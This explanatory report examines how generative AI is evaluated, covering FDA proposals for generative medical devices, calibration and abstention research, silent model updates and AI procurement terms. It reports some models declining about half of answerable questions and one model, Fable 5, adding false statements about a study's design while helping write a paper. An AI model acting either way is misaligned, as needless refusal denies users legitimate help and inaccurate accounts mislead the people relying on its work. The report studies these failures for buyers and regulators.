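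For free-text answers, the FDA suggests that makers set methods and pass marks in advance and base marking schemes on clinical guidelines or expert validation. The markers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The paper allows for a marker that is itself a language model, which should be independent in the same way.

Innolitics has promoted automated marking since 2024 and has a commercial interest in it because it builds such tests for device makers. It argues that automated marking would cost less, since experts could mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and a model trained on their marks could do the rest. It also proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the automated marker against acceptance rates above 95%.

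An automated marker that is 95% accurate may still not be accurate enough when errors are rare. Suppose 60 of a device's 2,000 answers are unsafe, and the marker is right about 95% of both safe and unsafe answers. It flags 57 unsafe answers and 97 safe ones, giving an apparent failure rate of 7.7% when the true rate is 3%. Clinicians could correct the overcount by reviewing the 154 flagged answers, but to find any of the three unsafe answers that the marker passed, they would also have to check at least a sample of the rest.

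### Testing the finished device

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) on its own. WSGR explains that a device's performance also depends on its instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves, its safety filters, the user interface and how people work with it. A foundation model might express doubt appropriately in its developer's tests but stop doing so when a device maker instructs it to keep answers short and reassuring, and tests of the model alone would not reveal the change.

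After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the paper describes five approaches in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a clinic but staff do not see its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients with set symptoms.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
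5. A prospective study follows real use, sometimes as a randomised trial.

The paper does not call for a prospective study of every device. Shadow deployment is particularly useful for testing predictions because the outputs cannot influence treatment and so cannot prevent the outcomes they predict. But since clinicians do not act on the outputs, it cannot show whether they would notice the device's errors. The paper recognises that, for some uses, the human-AI team may be the right thing to measure.

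Clinical confirmation also needs a standard of comparison. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether some devices should be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or nothing at all. That comparison could justify a device that performs worse than a doctor where no doctor is available, but not in a hospital where the device would replace a doctor's advice.

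Lenz considers the five approaches reasonable and notes that they have precedents in other devices, but expects difficulty with sample sizes, on which the FDA has asked for advice. For example, to be 95% confident that a dangerous answer occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a maker would need about 3,000 representative conversations without a single such answer. Actors playing patients would struggle to produce that many. Automated benchmarks could, but the conversations would be less realistic.

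### Foundation models and their suppliers

A device maker that builds on another company's language model may not know what data the developer used or where the model fails. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency and, with the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to it in a submission. The file might include the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results by subgroup, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

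The arrangement would help the agency's reviewers most. The device maker and hospitals might not see the file. Developers may not take part. The paper acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and raises the question of what would make a voluntary file useful.

Updates are a more immediate problem, because a supplier can change its model while the device maker changes nothing, and the earlier evidence may no longer apply. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and has also proposed rerunning a set of tests every night. After a change, the device could be retested on the benchmarks it passed before sale, possibly under a predetermined change control plan.

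Without the reproducibility results from R.1, the maker could not use nightly tests to tell an update from the model's usual variation. If an unchanged model gives a different recommendation on about 2% of cases from one night to the next, 4 different recommendations in 200 cases are normal, but 20 suggest that something has changed.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after sale. Uncertainty here means what the agency does not know about the device, not the uncertainty a device should report about an answer.

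The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model update. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model. The FDA asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this work and how to evaluate those agents.

The consultancy Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. A premarket study covers one version of a device in one population, and Innolitics argues that monitoring catches failures no such study could predict. This argument is sound for generative devices, whose users will type things no tester thought of. Innolitics also says that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. That explains why makers would welcome the exchange, but it isn't a reason for patients to welcome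 it.

The case against it is that the first patients would use a device whose risks nobody had properly measured, and monitoring might not find those risks quickly. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous answer and the device handles 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 people a month receive one. Clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 500 conversations would have about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. They would be more likely to find one by reviewing conversations that the device or another model had flagged as risky, provided the flags were reliable.

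The FDA may also hesitate to rely on data collected after sale. Lenz points out that earlier guidance already allowed such data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but says that in her firm's experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept it. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Those powers would matter a great deal for 510(k) devices, which generally need no monitoring plan now. A lighter review before sale would be hard to defend if the maker could later neglect the monitoring that justified it.

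### What the comments argued

The consultation drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Commenters disagree about what that aim requires, though few would dispute the aim itself.

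The most detailed objections from business concern the grid and the comparison with doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because makers might describe similar devices differently. It warns that small differences in description could bring very different obligations, which would encourage makers to design around the boundaries. It also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It argues that a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment differs greatly from one that recommends changing a medicine now.

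The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests human-like general ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a device is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties remain. This is a good objection, because a doctor who passes an exam on difficult cases can usually handle easy ones, but a model's success on one set of questions is weaker evidence about another. The practical difference may be small, though, since the FDA's ten elements are already mostly specific skills, and makers would choose among them based on intended use.

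Device makers had resisted new rules in earlier consultations. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the trade association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Responses to the FDA's 2025 request for comment on monitoring were similarly divided, with MedTech Dive reporting that companies wanted the agency to use its existing frameworks and patients wanted stronger reporting after sale. In its comments that year, the National Health Council, a patient organisation, asked the FDA to require labels that explain a device's known limitations and when human oversight is advisable. Such a label would complement S.3, because a device that fails to detect its own uncertainty cannot warn the user about it.

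In 2026, provider groups' main concern was that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice support their position. But the makers often lack data on patients' outcomes, so they cannot do all the evaluation themselves.

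## Which assumptions behind the medical rules fail for general-purpose AI?

Generative medical devices are hard to test, but each still has a medical purpose and a maker that answers to the FDA. A language model bought to summarise contracts or answer staff questions usually has neither. The medical rules assume that a system has one intended use, that experts agree on how to establish the right answer, and that a score has a fixed meaning. They also assume that a qualified person can take over, that the system stays the same until its maker changes it, and that a regulator hears about failures and can force a recall. All six assumptions hold imperfectly in medicine, and some fail badly outside it.

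### One intended use

The evidence for a medical device applies to its intended use. DermaSensor's results, for example, are little evidence of how well it would screen healthy skin. Doctors sometimes use devices in other ways, but they can check the label to see which use the evidence covers. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a company may license one for drafting emails and later find that staff are asking it about tax.

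A model's performance can differ greatly even between tasks that sound alike. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find five kinds of error in AI-written text. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where random guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scored 83% at finding fabricated facts but only 54% at finding violations of instructions. The tests used different collections of text, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a buyer who chose the model for its score on fabricated facts and used it to find violations of instructions would get results barely better than chance.

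Model rankings on tests of factual knowledge also vary by field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The top models in the six fields came from three different companies, so an overall ranking would not have identified the best model for every department.

### An agreed reference standard

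In medicine, a biopsy, a later diagnosis or a panel of experts can often establish the right answer. Experts may disagree about how to define a condition, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did about sepsis, but either definition can be applied to the same patient records. Much office work has no comparable way to establish a right answer. Several summaries of a contract may be acceptable, and two lawyers may disagree about which clause matters most.

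Scoring can go wrong even when a question has one short answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. Two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both checked for correctness. But both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the scoring rules treated them as abstentions. The researchers had to correct 247 of the 1,420 labels (17%), a problem the agreement rate had hidden because both raters made the same mistake.

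The reference answers may also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. According to an encyclopedia article on the benchmark, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. If the estimate is right, a model that answered all those questions correctly with 100% confidence would score about 70% and appear overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

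### A score with a fixed meaning

Even in medicine, the meaning of a score can depend on where it is used. The same high DermaSensor score, for example, indicates a lower chance of malignancy where skin cancer is rarer. A clinic can still measure that chance, because the score always comes from the same calculation and refers to the same outcome.

A language model produces text, so a buyer first has to decide which number to treat as its confidence. One option is to use token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes an answer one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out the usual formula for the probability of a whole answer:

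P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 5-token answer has a probability of 77% and a 20-token answer has a probability of 36%. The longer answer may say the same thing and be just as likely to be true.

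An open-ended question shows a second problem. Suppose a company asks a model why a shipment was late, and the model gives these probabilities to the possible answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| A storm closed the port. | 30% |
| Customs officers held the shipment. | 20% |
| The shipment got stuck in customs. | 20% |
| A customs inspection delayed it. | 20% |
| Customs took too long to release it. | 10% |

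The most probable wording blames the storm, but the four wordings that blame customs have a combined probability of 70%. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

The 70% means that the model would blame customs in about 70% of its answers, not that there is a 70% chance that customs caused the delay. If the real cause was a strike that the company's documents never mentioned, every answer in the table is wrong. To find out how reliable such an answer is, the company would need to test the model on many similar questions with known answers and count how often it was right when 70% of the probability went to one explanation.

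Token probabilities can be far too high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The average probability was 97.3%, but only 296 decisions (53.4%) were correct. Rescaling the probabilities lowered the average to 53.1%, almost exactly the true rate. But the probabilities were still a poor guide to which decisions to trust, because the AUC for separating right decisions from wrong ones was 0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after it.

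Many buyers cannot get token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) and received them from 164 (23%).

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A buyer can ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is only generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence instead of how often they are right. This is a good reason to test the numbers, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the same 554 decisions averaged 54.7%, close to the true rate without any rescaling. However, it separated right decisions from wrong ones no better than token probabilities did, with an AUC of 0.65.

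Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. For *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper led by OpenAI researchers, the researchers asked an open-source model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a precise date with no sign of doubt, so a user would have had to ask more than once to see that the model was unreliable on this question.

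Dates are easy to compare, but sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning. The user collects several answers, and a second model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, as defined in *HalluScan* (2026), is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose the company asks about its shipment ten times, and the cause is customs in seven answers and the storm in three. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. The entropy for the three birthdays is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

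Semantic entropy measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores 0, the best possible result. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that the measure is unreliable on its own because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers. Semantic entropy also requires several answers to every question, which raises the cost. Because the score isn't a probability, the buyer still has to find out how often answers with an entropy of 0.61 are right.

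### Calibration in current models

Early research suggested that post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model to people's preferences, damaged its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which this training distorted the model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites 2023 research in which such models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. Calibration varies much more among newer models, and some are slightly underconfident.

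ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

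The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because its Brier score equalled the leader's to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence, since several of them were reasonably accurate.

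Two other studies compared models' stated confidence with their results on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of resolving each one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents and ran each question three times. One version of the test included only the relevant files, and the other added many irrelevant ones. The table includes two of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

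| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, with irrelevant files | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Fable 5, relevant files only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Fable 5, with irrelevant files | 88.2% | 80.5% |

The first row probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence. The model chose only conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, which favours those whose chances it had overestimated. It was also forecasting future work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. Its estimates still had some value for ranking the conjectures, since it resolved 4 of the 17 it had put at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

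Sánchez's figures may also overstate the models' overconfidence, because a later audit found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers for their format. When irrelevant files were present, the models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of the answers originally graded wrong. That share fell to about 50% on a provisional regrading.

Comparisons between tasks give the strongest evidence that a confidence score has no fixed meaning. Liu and colleagues tested five "decision models", which choose between preset verdicts and return a probability for each. Differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between models only 15%. On one task, the most overconfident model, gpt-6-luna, was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. A buyer therefore learns more about what a 90% score means by testing the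 model on their own task than by reading its calibration results on other tasks.

The difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, but it had a calibration error of 46% on *Humanity's Last Exam* in results dated February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article on that benchmark. The two tests use different measures, and some of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong, but neither is likely to explain an error of that size.

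### Abstention in current models

Models have become much better at declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only if they were confident, then measured how often a model that did not get a question right gave a wrong answer instead of partly answering or declining. In November 2025, this hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 64% for xAI's Grok 4. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

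The published figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 39% of the questions correctly and 49% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. The two question sets differ, but the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer more often. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Some larger models have declined too often, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026).

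Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can abstain often, although earlier evidence raised concern. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Three months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported results for two reasoning models on SimpleQA, a factual test. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the guessing that remains to tests that reward lucky answers.

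A model may also abstain for reasons unrelated to doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding an answer option could make models decline questions they were able to answer. A change to the buyer's instructions could therefore alter the abstention rate.

Sadi and colleagues tested five open-weight models and found that they often guessed when they weren't instructed to abstain. The researchers removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time. Across both versions of the questions, three-quarters of the wrong answers expressed no doubt, so users could seldom have recognised a guess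 from its wording.

### Someone qualified to take over

When a retinal device gives no result, the clinic knows that the patient needs an eye specialist, although patients in Google's Thai study had trouble reaching one. When a general-purpose assistant declines to answer, it is less obvious who should take over. It might decline questions about employment law, a chemical's storage temperature and a fault in a spreadsheet. Each would need a different expert, and a small organisation may have none of them. If the assistant asks the user for clarification, it returns the question to someone who may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

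As models take on more difficult work, fewer people can check it. Khaitan and colleagues chose geometric analysis partly because their team included specialists who could judge whether the solutions were correct and important. They also had computer-checked proofs, but most business advice can't be checked that way.

One alternative is to pass doubtful cases to another model. Liu and colleagues tested this with a chain of their decision models, each passing its least confident cases to the next. The chain improved on the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three kinds of error. But it was no better at finding contradictions and only 0.7 points better at finding violations of instructions, the two tasks on which the models' confidence was least reliable. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail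 on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading.

### A version that stays the same

The maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission to change it significantly, although some models, such as the second Epic sepsis model, differ between hospitals. Most buyers of general-purpose AI use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it without telling them.

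Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes at 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months, recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token, and compared each day's figures with the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, but would have had about six at the average rate, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

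Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which buyers might expect to be stable because their weights are published. These models probably made up about four in five of the endpoints, so their share of the changes was only somewhat higher than their share of the endpoints. The method cannot show what changed or whether the answers got worse. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers the researchers contacted, would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

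Other changes have had visible effects. Chauvin and colleagues report that users of Grok on the social network X received a version with altered background instructions three times in 2025. The company blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to measure the effect of an update. The buyer runs the same test requests through both versions and counts how often the outcome changes, for example from an answer to an abstention:

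D = P(outcome with old version ≠ outcome with new version)

If a supplier replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, D on SimpleQA would be at least 51%, because abstentions rise from 1% to 52%. Accuracy would fall only from 24% to 22%, so a buyer who tracked only accuracy would be unprepared when staff received about 520 of every 1,000 such questions instead of 10. The buyer also needs to track accuracy, because D would not detect an update that replaced right answers with wrong ones.

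### Incident reports and recalls

American device makers must file incident reports. These rarely reveal poor calibration, but they let the FDA notice patterns of harm that no single hospital could see. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, although makers begin most recalls themselves.

Some general AI laws also provide for reporting severe incidents and withdrawing dangerous systems. A wrong answer about a contract would rarely qualify for either, so the public usually learns of such failures only if a customer publicises them. Sánchez describes a case in which Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, gave him accurate tables but also three false statements about the study's design. He found the errors by checking the source documents.

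Without shared reports, a fault that affects many companies can look like an isolated error to each of them. Suppose an update causes one serious error in every 10,000 requests, and 50 companies each make 10,000 requests a month. In the first month, a typical company sees one error or none and has little reason to suspect the update. A regulator that received all the reports would have about 50.

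Withdrawing a faulty version of a hosted model would be easier than recalling a medical device, because the supplier can replace it for every customer at once. Outside the cases those laws cover, however, the supplier decides whether and when to replace it.

### Buying a configured system for one task

The main reply to these objections is that organisations seldom buy a model on its own. They buy a system configured for a defined task, such as finding renewal dates in supplier contracts, and can test that system much as a hospital would test a device.

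This largely restores the first assumption. The buyer can state an intended use and choose a model on evidence from that use. Even a narrow test can reveal large differences between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 invented species and allowed them to reply "NA" if they didn't know the species. The models gave false classifications for between 0.5% (gpt-5-nano) and 92% (llama-3.2-3b-instruct) of the invented species. A buyer would also need to include real species, to check that the model still answers when it should. Stating an intended use also doesn't limit the system to that use if it still answers when staff ask about something else.

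Whether a configured system has a reference standard depends on the task. Two people can check a renewal date against the contract, but they may never agree on whether a clause is unfair. Narrowing the system's task to identifying unfair clauses does not give them a reference standard to check against.

Configuration only partly restores the meaning of a score. A buyer with enough checked cases can recalibrate the score, as the researchers did for GPT-4.1, but the recalibrated score may be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also depends on the documents the model is given. In Sánchez's study, adding irrelevant files while keeping the same questions widened the gap between Fable 5's stated confidence and its accuracy from about 2 percentage points to 8. A supplier's demonstration that uses only relevant files could therefore make the score look more trustworthy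 than it would be with the buyer's own files.

Defining the task also lets a buyer name someone to receive deferred cases. For example, a contracts team can check a doubtful renewal date if its manager allows time for it.

Whether the last two assumptions hold depends on the supplier and the law. A configured system that uses a hosted model can change whenever the host changes the model. Open-weight models can also run on other companies' computers, as they did in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, so open weights prevent such changes only if the buyer keeps and runs its own copy. Even then, the buyer would not hear about failures at other organisations using the same model unless the developer or another body collected and shared the reports.

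## Which requirements could a buyer of general-purpose AI adopt?

A buyer that configures a model for one task can adopt much of what medical regulators require. Because no regulator will enforce these requirements, the buyer has to put them in the contract. Governments have drafted AI purchasing terms that other buyers can copy. These terms cover testing, monitoring and human oversight in some detail but almost entirely omit calibration. American terms now also require language models to acknowledge uncertainty.

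### What American agencies ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its main text on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers contracts from tenders issued since autumn 2025. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and the contract must let them keep evaluating the system afterwards, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own data, which should resemble the data the system will handle and should not be accessible to the vendor. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The memo does not mention calibration, confidence scores or abstention.

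A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements an executive order that is mainly about political bias. The memo requires contracts for language models to include the order's principles, including that a model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies must also request a model card or similar document, and may ask how a model's benchmark scores on ambiguous questions compare with its scores on straightforward ones. Of the provisions in both memos, this comparison is the closest to measuring whether a model expresses doubt at the right times. The second memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

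A third, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for high-impact AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as a person's rights or access to benefits. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide adequate human oversight and a way to appeal, and must stop or pause any high-impact use that fails the minimum requirements.

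The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has turned some of this policy into a standard clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy the agency can use before it completes formal rulemaking. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty in the circumstances specified in OMB's memo. The government may run automated assessments and suspend use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that significantly worsens the model's outputs.

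According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, these terms override any conflicting terms of service. This puts the buyer in a strong position, but the duty to acknowledge uncertainty is still vague. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the new wording broadly. Also, without an agreed test, neither side can show whether a model acknowledges uncertainty often enough.

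### European, British and voluntary texts

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document that public bodies may use, but they are not an official Commission position. They copy much of the AI Act into a contract, including its rules on human oversight and on testing against thresholds set in advance. The supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and pays for any auditor it hires. It also pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier has not met its obligations.

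The clauses do not mention calibration or abstention, and the annex on accuracy consists of one instruction, to describe the required levels. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells uses the accuracy article as his main example of how little the 2025 revision changed. His criticism is fair, since the annex doesn't help a buyer that doesn't know which levels to require. A lighter version for systems that are not high-risk covers similar subjects and is equally unofficial, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026).

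The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises departments to keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. A supplier has to follow this advice only if a department writes it into a contract.

In *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, the engineering association IEEE argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits AI, so it has published a voluntary standard, IEEE 3119-2025, which is 177 pages long and costs $179. The standard sets out steps for a purchasing team, such as defining the problem, preparing the tender and evaluating vendors. The team must still decide how accurate a particular system needs to be.

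### Seven requirements for a letter-sorting system

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 letters a week and buys a language-model system to send each one to the right department. The system defers 12% of them (1,200) to staff and sorts the other 8,800 itself. The estimates below are based on staff taking four minutes to read and sort each letter.

| Requirement | Evidence from the supplier | Cost to the agency | Does it carry over from medicine? |
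|---|---|---|---|
| Test the configured system | Version, settings and its own test report | About 133 hours, once | Intact, if people can agree on the right answers |
| Give an interval with every figure | Number of cases and errors | Almost nothing | Intact |
| Report abstentions, with a worst-case count | Results for every case, including deferred ones | Almost nothing after the test | Intact for sorting, adapted for free text |
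| Check calibration on the buyer's cases | A confidence score for each case | About 53 hours per check | Adapted, and not at all without a score or agreed answers |
| Give notice of changes and repeat the test | Advance access to the new version | A few hours per update | Adapted |
| Set drift thresholds with a stated response | Logs and a way to restore the old version | About 10 hours a week | Adapted |
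| Name and staff the people who receive deferred cases | Expected deferral rate by type of letter | 80 hours a week | Adapted |

### Testing the configured system

The agency could take 1,000 recent letters at random and have two clerks sort each one independently. That is 2,000 readings, or 133 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. If the clerks still disagree about 5% of letters after discussion, the agency should rewrite its sorting rules before it buys anything, because a measured error rate of 2% would mean very little.

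The agency should test the system with the same instructions, reference documents and filters it will have when staff use it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a March draft of its clause, has useful wording for this. It reserves the government's right to run its own benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and requires the contractor to provide the tools for doing so. An agency that buys through a reseller should also ask, as OMB suggests, for details of any instructions, fine-tuning and filters the reseller has added to the model.

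Real letters contain personal information, so the agency may need to run the test on its own network. This adds technical work that the 133 hours do not include.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A supplier that advertises 98% accuracy may have tested 200 letters and got 196 right. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 95% to 99%. On 8,800 letters a week, that could mean between about 70 and 440 errors. The supplier can calculate the interval in a minute, so it has no good reason to leave it out. Like several scans from one patient, letters written on the same template provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated letters.

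A buyer can also work backwards from the error rate it will accept. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 149 sorted letters would be

0.98^149 = 0.049

or just under 5%. Finding none therefore supports an error rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The check takes about 10 hours. For a limit of 0.5%, the agency would need 598 letters without an error, which takes about 40 hours.

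A system that passes could still make up to 176 mistakes a week, which is 2% of 8,800 letters. A good system would also usually fail the test, since one with a true error rate of 1% would have no errors in 149 letters only about 22% of the time. With 1,000 sorted letters, the agency could allow up to 12 errors and still support a rate below 2%, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time. The extra reading takes 57 hours, which a supplier confident in its product might reasonably offer to pay for.

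A sample of all letters also reveals little about rare ones. If 2% of letters are urgent, a sample of 149 contains about three. An agency that worries about urgent letters should test at least 149 of them separately. Staff have to identify those letters themselves, because urgent letters that the system has misfiled will be among the ordinary mail.

### Deferred letters and the worst-case count

The FDA's suggestion to count every dropped case as a failure works just as well for letters. Here are two hypothetical suppliers, each tested on the same 1,000 letters.

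| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sorted | 880 | 960 |
| Errors among sorted letters | 9 (1.0%) | 25 (2.6%) |
| Letters sorted correctly, out of all 1,000 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Staff time for deferred letters, per week | 80 hours | 27 hours |
| Total errors per week, if staff sort 98% of deferred letters correctly | 114 | 258 |

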